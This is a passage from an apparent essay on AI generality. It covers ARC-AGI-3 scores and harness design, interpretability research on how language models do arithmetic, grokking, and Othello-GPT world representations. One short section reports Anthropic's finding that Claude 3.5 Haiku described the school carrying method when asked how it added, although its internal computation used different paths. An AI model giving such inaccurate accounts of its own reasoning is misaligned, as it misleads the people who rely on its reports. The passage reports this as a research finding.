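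The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the games' designers tried to keep prior knowledge from helping. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and rely only on ideas such as that objects persist, shapes have an inside and things fall. Designers were supposed to avoid resemblances to existing video games. They also aimed to reject any level that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 tries. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" for testing commercial models, and 55 are fully private for a competition.

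The human baseline comes from 486 members of the public, who tried 414 candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. Ten people made one attempt each at every game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this threshold, so it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

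Scores depend on how many actions the AI system takes. If people who completed a level took a median of h actions and the system takes a actions, its score for the level is (h/a)². A system that needs 20 actions where people needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Systems get limited extra credit for beating the human median, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning does not lower the score.

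*momom2's Shortform* calls this "basically p-hacking," because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed and the squared penalty pushes scores below human level toward zero. The criticism has some merit. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so a model that scores 40% may be close to an ordinary person. But a score of 0.4% is very poor whichever baseline is used.

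### The same harness with different models

ARC Prize's standard harness gives a model almost no help. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and asks for an action. The model can leave notes for itself in its visible reply, but it has no tools and can't run code.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games in this harness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why they failed. The models often identified what a key did but didn't turn that into a rule they could use for planning. They also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on tactics from those games. In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second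 level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from its mistake. These failures closely match what the interpolation form of the deflationary view predicts.

In the same harness and on the same set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. This increase counts against the view that the apparent general intelligence comes from the software around the model. Comparing models from one company is safest here, because different companies' models may not have been connected to the test in equivalent ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older service that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If it had, the connection explains part of the gap between Sol's score and Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2%.

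### The same model with different harnesses

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled by Sol's low score and looked at what the standard harness did between moves. It discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

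OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning between moves and replaced the cutoff with compaction, which summarizes a long history. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI already uses both of the new settings in ChatGPT and Codex.

ARC Prize then tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, with and without these features. It calls the version with them the Provider Adapter harness.

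| Model and reasoning effort | Games | Standard harness | With reasoning kept and history summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | Semi-private | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | Semi-private | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | Semi-private | 54.8% | 99.9% |
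| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort hardly matters with the adapter. The difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may be chance, because ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run for each score. Effort matters a lot in the standard harness, but Astra did better there with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain why, but a model with its private reasoning turned off may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

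Sol's 38.3% and Astra's 98.6% come from different sets of games, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much better Astra is. There is also no agreed way to adjust for this. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results*, as of November 20, 2026, lists scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Each entry has one score, with no harness specified. The score for GPT-6, 99.95%, is clearly Astra's score with the adapter, so the newer scores may depend on memory features too.

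### Why the gains can't be divided into shares

The 62.7 points Astra scored with the standard harness can't all be credited to the model, because Astra couldn't make a single move without a harness. There is therefore no score for the model alone against which to measure how much a harness adds.

The improvement over the previous model can't be split between the model and the harness either, because their shares depend on which changes first. Going from Sol in the standard harness (7.8%) to Astra at maximum effort in the adapter (98.6%) is a gain of 90.8 points. If the model changes first, it adds 54.9 points and the harness adds 35.9, so the model accounts for 60% of the gain. The reverse order requires an estimate, because ARC Prize lists only the one score for Sol. If changing the harness first added 25 points to Sol's score on the semi-private games, as it did on the public ones, Sol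 would reach 32.8%. Replacing it with Astra would then add 65.8 points, or 72% of the gain.

The shares depend on the order because the effect of a harness depends on the model inside it. Remembering earlier reasoning helps little if that reasoning was wrong, and a model that is good at working out rules benefits little from this skill if it forgets the rules after each move. Asking how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the harness is therefore like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. The 100% ceiling also limits the gain that can be measured, since Astra had only 37.3 points left to gain.

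The effect of a harness also depends on the task. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 and a harness that researchers at Duke University had built while working with three of the public games. On a variant of another game, Opus scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On a different game, it scored 0% both ways. Any claim about a harness's effect therefore has to specify the model and the task. Changing the harness added 35.9 points for Astra at maximum effort on the semi-private games, and changing OpenAI's model from Sol to Astra in the standard harness added 54.9 points.

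### Memory or knowledge of the games?

A harness can raise a score by containing the answers. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize built one that replays human solutions and gets nearly full marks on the public games. Its score doesn't measure the model's ability, because it comes entirely from people who had already solved those games.

Retained reasoning and compaction, by contrast, provide no information about what a key does in a game the model has not yet played. Retained reasoning is text the model wrote earlier in the same game, and compaction summarizes that game's history. François Chollet, the co-founder of ARC Prize, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, makes the same distinction. According to The Decoder, he responded to OpenAI's results by saying that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" are off limits, but that general settings available to every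 customer are acceptable as long as testers report them and their cost. By that standard, the adapter supplied memory, while the knowledge of the games came from Astra.

Some harnesses fall in between. Two examples are on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most results are self-reported and all those for ARC-AGI-3 are on the public games. Retrodict, which makes the model check each proposed rule against the recorded history of the game before it makes more moves, has a score of 99.9%. The other, baseline1, has the model write a program that simulates the game, and has a reported score of 99.0%. These designs needn't contain facts about any particular game, but a person supplied the method of investigation, which is part of what the test is supposed to measure. A more elaborate harness doesn't guarantee a good result. ARC Prize's adaptation of OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant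 with memory and code tools, scored 5.2%.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 got that score with a harness, the software around the model, and argues that the official score of 30.16% shows "how much intelligence gets left on the table without a harness." That may be true, but without an exact description of what the harness told the model, nobody can tell whether the extra points came from memory, method or hints.

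ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to work in the standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down. OpenAI replies that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and deploys them the same way. The human testers also kept their memories between moves, so on this point the adapter seems to me to give the fairer comparison with people.

Models could also have gained knowledge through training, and changing the harness can't reveal that. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives an example from an older test in the series, in which numbers stand for colors. Google's Gemini 3 correctly called 3 green although nobody had told it the code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC material. It made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to block that kind of preparation, but a company could still train a model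 on thousands of invented games of the same general type. The comparison of harnesses is therefore strong evidence against the software form of the deflationary view but provides much less evidence about the interpolation form.

The division between model and harness is also not permanent. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes that step-by-step reasoning began as an outside technique for GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. The paper predicts that the most general ideas from today's harnesses will also be built into models. If that happens, ideas now credited to the software will have to be credited to the model.

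### Notes and programs that Astra wrote

Astra developed a shorthand for the games while playing them. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1," lists in order the changes to make to two mechanisms, which Astra identified by the numbers of their colors. Other notes recorded each control's coordinates, or the turn number and the player's position and direction. ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact, and describes them as symbolic models of the games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in the summer that Opus 5 had already done something similar, translating games into algebra and writing equations for reflections.

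With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human median on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep using more actions than people even after they could finish the games, because it thought they would need much more exploration. However, the run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

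In a separate experiment, ARC Prize used a harness called PRO-LONG to give Astra a sandbox, a closed-off space where it could write and run code. Astra made new tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program called maze_solver.py to find routes. It then wrote separate programs to handle combat, predict where the patrols would go, and check its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers could not run code. None of the scores in the table above depended on tools like these.

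The maze solver is a rule-based program, and a Python interpreter executed it exactly, which a language model might have failed to do over a long search. Symbolic software therefore did help to solve the maze. But the program handles only one game. A much weaker model given the finished file might get through the same maze, then have nothing to use in the next game. The ability to work out the rules and write a suitable program carried over from game to game, and that ability came from Astra, which used the sandbox to test its attempts.

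Block's argument about his lookup table supports the same conclusion. He denied the machine credit for its clever replies because its programmers had thought of them all beforehand, but nobody at OpenAI or ARC Prize wrote the patrol program. An accountant who builds a spreadsheet gets credit for the method even though the computer does the sums, and I can't see why a model that builds one should be treated differently. The question of credit also comes up when a model writes a mathematical proof and a separate program checks it.

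Credit is harder to assign when a person has told the model what kind of program to write. In several entries on the community leaderboard, the model is instructed to build a simulation of the game and plan with it. The person deserves credit for that strategy, and the model for working out what to simulate. PRO-LONG is also a specialized setup, built by a group that helped ARC Prize test the games early on, so some of the habits Astra showed in it may have come from the setup rather than from Astra.

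Astra did something close to what Marcus himself has described as the goal. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he praised a hybrid system but noted that its makers had built it for one purpose. He wanted a general system "that can induce what is needed for the particular occasion." A model that writes a new solver for each unfamiliar game fits that description fairly well, at least within these games. Marcus can fairly say that this confirms the value of symbolic programs. But it also means that the model's generality can produce the symbolic part, in which case the symbolic part can't be used to explain that generality away.

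### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its reasons concern the games, so they would apply whichever harness a model used. The games are small and share one format. Their mechanics are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each game has a fixed goal that the player can reach. In much of ordinary life and work, a person may have to decide what is worth doing, and may never find out whether it was the best choice. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

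Results on other tests partly support this caution. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. It did better than its predecessor on some long tasks and worse on others, including scientific programming. A model can evidently get much better at learning unfamiliar games without getting better at everything else.

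## Does a model do arithmetic by heuristics or by a general procedure?

Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that it can work out unfamiliar games, but not whether it uses general methods or a very large stock of heuristics. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out which it uses. They have done this most thoroughly for arithmetic, where the general procedure is well known. Column addition needs intermediate results, such as the carry from each column, that researchers can search for in the network.

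### How researchers find and test a circuit

A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of parts. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, for example from a number to the equals sign after it. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) then process the information at each position. An MLP consists of thousands of neurons, whose activity depends on the input and raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens, either directly or through later layers.

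To find out which parts do the subtracting, researchers swap activity between two problems, a method called activation patching. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, a study that much of the later work builds on, used it on problems such as 226 − 68 = 158:

1. Give the model a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and record the activity of every part.
2. Give the model "226 − 68 =" and note the probabilities of 158 and 38.
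3. Run "226 − 68 =" again, but replace the activity of one part with its recorded activity from "21 + 17 =".
4. Measure how far the probability of 158 falls and the probability of 38 rises.

With P for a probability before the swap and P* for the same probability after it, the effect of the part is

½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ].

Suppose the swap raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. The effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5. A part that plays no role in the calculation has an effect of about zero. Researchers repeat this for every part, average over many problems and keep the parts with large effects as the candidate circuit.

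A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activity. It is easier to use but proves less, because the model might not use the answer where the probe finds it. Nikankin and colleagues used probes mainly to narrow the search. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, the probes could read the answer reliably only at the last position and only from layer 16 of 32 onward.

Researchers then test the circuit as a whole by replacing the activity of everything outside it with its average over many arithmetic problems, which removes any information about the current problem. If the model still favors the right answer, the circuit is enough to produce it.

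### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues applied these methods to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In the circuit they found, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the later layers produce the answer.

In Llama 3 8B, this circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by comparing the score of the right answer with the highest score of any answer. The test used only problems that the full model had answered correctly. If averaging out the whole network left the right answer with half the top score, for example, 96% would mean that the circuit alone raised it to 98% of the top score. The right answer could still come a close second, so 96% is not the share of problems the circuit got right.

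In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep performance high. Plots of each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem often showed a simple pattern. Some neurons were active when the result fell in a certain range, others when a number was even or left a certain remainder when divided, and others when the digits matched a pattern. One neuron in layer 24 was strongly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one such heuristic. A neuron counted as a match if the problems that most activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the heuristic covers.

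No single neuron of this kind can produce the answer 158. But suppose that three more neurons favor even results, results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and results between 140 and 165. If each neuron adds one point to every number it favors, the totals for some of the candidates are:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Remainder 3 after division by 5 | 140 to 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
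| 148 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| 160 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 |

Only 158 gets all four points. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, and some add much more than others.

To test whether the heuristics cause the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems the heuristic covers, and fell less on other problems. The model still got many of the covered problems right because other heuristics supported the same answer. Switching off neurons whose heuristics applied to a problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't.

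The model seems to get problems wrong by a narrow margin. On those problems, the applicable neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support than on the problems it solved. The researchers had suspected that too few heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong, but those problems had slightly more applicable neurons on average.

This is good evidence that these models do arithmetic by heuristics, and in one respect it is stronger than the similar finding about the small Othello network. Local rules can be enough to identify legal moves on a fixed board, but no rule of thumb covers all of arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues mention two limits of their study. People chose the types of heuristic, so the procedure could find only patterns that people recognize. The models they studied also read a number like 226 as a single token. Column addition works on separate digits, so a model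 that receives whole numbers has to extract the digits before it can add them that way.

### Two paths to 95

In 2025, Anthropic studied the internal activity of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it worked on problems including 36 + 59. The method identifies features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name, and traces how they affect one another.

The model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "a sum near 92." The other used only the last digits, and its feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to "the sum ends in 5." Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95. The estimate was off by 3, but this method gives the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

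Neither path carries a 1. Yet when a user asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic traced the model's answer in that conversation and found the same two paths. The model had learned to explain addition from text written by people and had learned separately how to add, so its explanation is not evidence of how it added.

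The last-digit path is a memorized table of only a hundred pairs of digits, but the model also used it in many texts that don't look like arithmetic. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, here 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the model was adding. In each case, other parts of the model had to detect that a sum was needed and find the two numbers.

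### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something that looks much more like a single procedure. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. According to their analysis, the models represent a number *n* by its size together with its position on four circles:

*n*, and cos(2π*n*/*T*), sin(2π*n*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

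The period, *T*, is how far one has to count to return to the same point on the circle. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 36 share a point because they have the same last digit. The circle with period 2 has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. If the points also rise steadily with the size of the number, the circle becomes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

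With numbers in this form, a model can add by rotating. On the circle with period 10, 36 is 6/10 of a turn from the start and 59 is 9/10. Together they make 15/10, which is one full turn plus 5/10, so the sum ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, 36/100 plus 59/100 makes 95/100, which would give the whole answer if the model read it perfectly. Neighboring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise would turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are easier to tell apart on the circle with period 10, where they are 36 degrees apart, and on the circle with period 2, where they are on opposite sides.

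To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark varied the patching experiment. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its representation of that number. Inserting activity recorded from the correct sum raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34 units. Activity calculated from the helix formula raised it by up to 7.21, and a standard statistical summary of the same size raised it by up to 6.13. The formula therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses. The researchers also worked out roughly where each step happens. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

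They could not find out how layers 14 to 18 combine the two numbers. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identity cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they couldn't isolate that computation. They also found that the helix matters less in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models, and does worse than the statistical summary on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. They accept that rotation may be only one of several methods these models use.

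### Are these the same neurons?

Both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and their explanations conflict less than they seem to, because the same neuron can fit both. A neuron that favors even results is strongly active at 0, 2, 4 and so on, so its activity forms a wave with period 2. The activity of a neuron that favors a remainder of 3 after division by 5 forms a wave with period 5. A neuron that favors a range of results can be active at the crest of a slower wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark described GPT-J's most important neurons with waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the neurons' real values with values calculated from these waves preserved about 75% of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues treat periodic features as a real but partial view of a more complex mechanism.

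Researchers still disagree about whether one operation connects all these neurons. If the model uses a table, it learned each pair of digits separately, so it could have learned that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to one ending in 5 without learning that 7 and 9 give 6. If it adds by rotation, a single operation covers every pair. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step where the two explanations differ.

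Researchers could test whether a model uses rotation or a memorized table by controlling its training data. They would remove every sum in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, then test the trained model on those sums. A model that uses rotation should still get the last digit right, while a memorized table would have no entry for it. For existing models, the best available evidence is the kind Anthropic collected from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic found separate features for 6 and 9 and for 9 and 9, which suggests a table. But a method that looks for separate features might also divide one continuous rotation into a hundred pieces. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes how language models do arithmetic as an open question, with some studies pointing to heuristics and others to more structured mechanisms.

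### How training can produce a general procedure

A network that starts with shortcuts can go on to learn a general procedure. The best-known example comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers train a small network on some of the possible sums and withhold the rest. The network soon memorizes the training sums but fails on the withheld ones. If training continues on the same data, the network may suddenly start getting the withheld sums right too, long after it stopped making mistakes on the training sums. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking."

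The withheld sums make this convincing, since the network can't have memorized their answers. Nanda and colleagues found that small networks trained on modular addition learned to add by rotation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark took the idea from them. Zhong and colleagues found that some of these small networks use a different method, which they named "Pizza" to go with "Clock," the rotation method.

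One common explanation of grokking is that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit develop side by side, and training gradually favors the second because it can do the same job with smaller weights. This suggests that the general procedure replaces the shortcuts. But *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) found that the shortcuts survived in the variable-lookup network mentioned earlier.

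The network was a transformer with 37.8 million weights. Each program had 16 assignments, such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and then asked for the value of one variable. To find z, the network has to go from z to q, from q to b and from b to 8. Some chains had only one step and others had up to four, and every program contained irrelevant assignments as distractors. Training went through three phases:

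- At first, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time, roughly what guessing would give.
- It then jumped to 56% by using shortcuts, mainly answering with the number in the first line. This often works because long chains tend to start near the top of the program.
- Much later, it rose to over 99.9% on programs it had not trained on, wherever the answer was and however long the chain.

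The researchers then traced the answer through the trained network. They changed the number at the start of a chain, for example from 8 to 3, and recorded the network's activity. They then inserted that activity into a run of the original program, one place at a time. If the output changed to 3, the network was carrying the value at that place. In programs that the shortcut couldn't solve, the value moved along the chain from one assignment to the next in successive layers. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses one operation rather than learning each step separately.

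But the network still used the first-line shortcut. When the answer was in the first line, it usually sent the number straight to the end of the program early on, without following the chain. The general mechanism overrode the shortcut only when the shortcut would have been wrong. A network can therefore use both a heuristic and a general procedure, as this one does. A researcher who tested only programs with the answer in the first line would have found only the heuristic.

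The mechanism is also general only up to a limited number of steps. No program needed more than four. Each step takes place in a later layer than the one before, so a 12-layer network could not follow a chain of a hundred steps this way in a single pass.

Language models don't necessarily go through such a transition. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training and found that its arithmetic heuristics accumulated gradually. At every stage they examined, switching off a small number of these heuristics destroyed most of the model's accuracy, so that accuracy didn't come from some other method. One likely reason for the difference is the training data. Wu and colleagues designed their programs so that shortcuts would often fail, and training kept penalizing the network until it found a better method. The sums in ordinary text are mostly small,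 and a model that already gets those right gains little from a better method.

### What the studies of 2026 add

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether a model uses the same neurons however a problem is written. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations written as plain arithmetic, Python code and word problems. Performance varied widely with the form. The 8-billion-weight model got 97% of multiplications right as code, 75% as plain arithmetic and 65% as word problems.

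Even so, many of the most important neurons were the same in all three forms. Overlap doesn't prove that shared neurons do the same job, so Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved in one form but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also uses causal tests across tasks as well as overlap.

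The result fits Anthropic's findings on the reuse of addition features. It shows that the same neurons deliver the answer in each form, but not that the model works out the answer in the same way. These neurons are in the later layers, where the model is already producing its answer, so the copied activity may have contained the answer itself. Only 31% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three forms, although the sets usually overlapped.

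*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the carry in Qwen3-4B, a model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, while it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it needs each carry before it has written any of the columns that produce it. For example, in 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. Together, the tens and units come to 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51 hundreds. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the first digit is 6, and the full answer is 651.

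Qwen3-4B appears to track this amount as a noisy continuous quantity and then round it. If so, it should make most of its mistakes when the amount is close to a whole number. A small error at 0.98, for example, can produce a carry that shouldn't be there, while the same error at 1.51 does no harm. The model's mistakes followed this pattern closely. When the researchers pushed the model's activity toward a higher carry, the digit it wrote went up by one, and borderline cases needed a smaller push than clear ones. In another test, they used probes to read the column sum and the carry, and recalculated the digits that looked inconsistent. The carry was the weak point, since supplying its true value raised this method's accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

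The model seems to use one method for every column, whatever the digits are, as a general procedure would. But it estimates the carry, whereas the school method calculates it exactly, so its method is not clearly a heuristic or a general procedure. Wen and colleagues relied largely on probes and on activity in the last layer and did not trace the whole circuit, so it is unclear how the model makes this estimate.

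Similar mistakes occur in much larger models. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of Claude's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini's. In one, the model misaligned the two numbers, as if it had shifted one of them sideways. In the other, it carried from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10.

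For several models, errors on borderline carries were roughly independent. If a model gets each one wrong with probability *p*, it has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting all *n* right. Adding 75-digit numbers typically involves 15 borderline carries, so a model with a 5% error rate on each would get them all right about 46% of the time. Bie and colleagues conclude that models have not found a reliable way to add and use error-prone strategies. The models are unreliable, but their errors are also what one would expect from a column method with occasional slips, not from heuristics for small sums. The study looked only at answers, so it can't show which method produced them.

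In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models and found that, unlike in addition, the errors did not cluster around borderline carries. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. For 47 × 38 = 1786, a typical mistake would be 1766 rather than 1776.

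Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than it tracks the exact digit. This would make sense if the model represents digits on circles, because odd and even digits are at opposite points on the circle with period 2. But they didn't intervene in the model to check. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models (about 70% and 68%) and absent in the small Llama and Gemma models, which were much less accurate overall. An explanation of how one model multiplies may therefore be wrong for another model of the same size.

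### What small and old models show about current ones

Almost all the studies of internal activity used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and one of these, GPT-J, dates from 2021. How far their results apply to current models depends on the claim. Wu and colleagues needed only one network to show that a transformer can learn a general mechanism without a programmer building it in. Showing that language models in general add with heuristics requires evidence from many models. Nikankin and colleagues got similar results with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, so greater size doesn't automatically produce a better method. But both models belong to the same family and read numbers in the same way.

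A bigger difference is that current models don't have to answer in one pass. A model can write out a long addition column by column in its reasoning trace. The carry is then a digit in the text, which the model can read back exactly, instead of a noisy quantity inside the network. The model could follow the school method even if it looked up every one-digit sum in a memorized table, as people do. It's still open whether a method built from such pieces counts as general, but studies of one-pass answers can't rule that out.

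Models can also leave the arithmetic to software. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on long sums when it could run code, and its remaining mistakes came from not using the tool or from copying the result wrongly. Anyone with access to GPT-6 Astra could repeat the test without code to see whether the old errors persist. Studying Astra's internal computation requires its weights, which OpenAI keeps private. Outside researchers can do this work only on models with public weights and depend on companies to study the rest, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

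## Do models represent the worlds they describe?

For arithmetic, researchers know which procedure to look for, but most tasks have no textbook method. Someone giving a visitor directions relies on a mental map of the town, and can use the same map to answer a new question, such as how to get around a closed bridge. If a neural network builds a similar representation from its training data, it can draw on that representation for new tasks, and its success is harder to attribute to separate rules of thumb.

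### What counts as a world model

A world model is an internal representation that mirrors the structure of a domain and that the system uses to predict or act in it. To show that a network has one, researchers need evidence of three things. First, a probe can read the information from the network's activity. Second, the network uses that information, so that intervening on it changes the output as the domain's rules would predict. Third, the structure of the representation matches that of the domain. If two routes end at the same street corner, for example, the network must treat them as ending in the same place.

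*MetaOthello* (2026) gives a weak working definition of a world model as a representation "sufficient to reconstruct the latent state" of whatever process produces the data. In a board game, this means keeping track of where the pieces are. Stronger definitions also require coherence, meaning that all of the network's answers fit one consistent world, or the ability to plan by working out the consequences of actions not yet taken.

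In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, AI researcher Melanie Mitchell describes a scale, proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, that ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. A look-up table covers only questions whose answers it stores. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5 percent heavier.

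### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for world models comes from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same color, and the trapped discs change color.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the names of the squares played, such as "E3, D3," without the rules or any information about a board. In that opening, Black's disc on E3 flips the one on E4, and White's disc on D3 flips the one on D4, but the input mentions neither E4 nor D4.

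After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. In a separate run, the researchers trained the network without any games that opened with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. It made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time in test games that it could not have memorized.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only weight and add up activity, got more than 20% of squares wrong, while more powerful probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, recalls being unimpressed, because a powerful probe might itself work out the board from a record of the moves. The same kind of probe got about 26% of squares wrong on an untrained network, which is evidence against this objection but doesn't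 rule it out.

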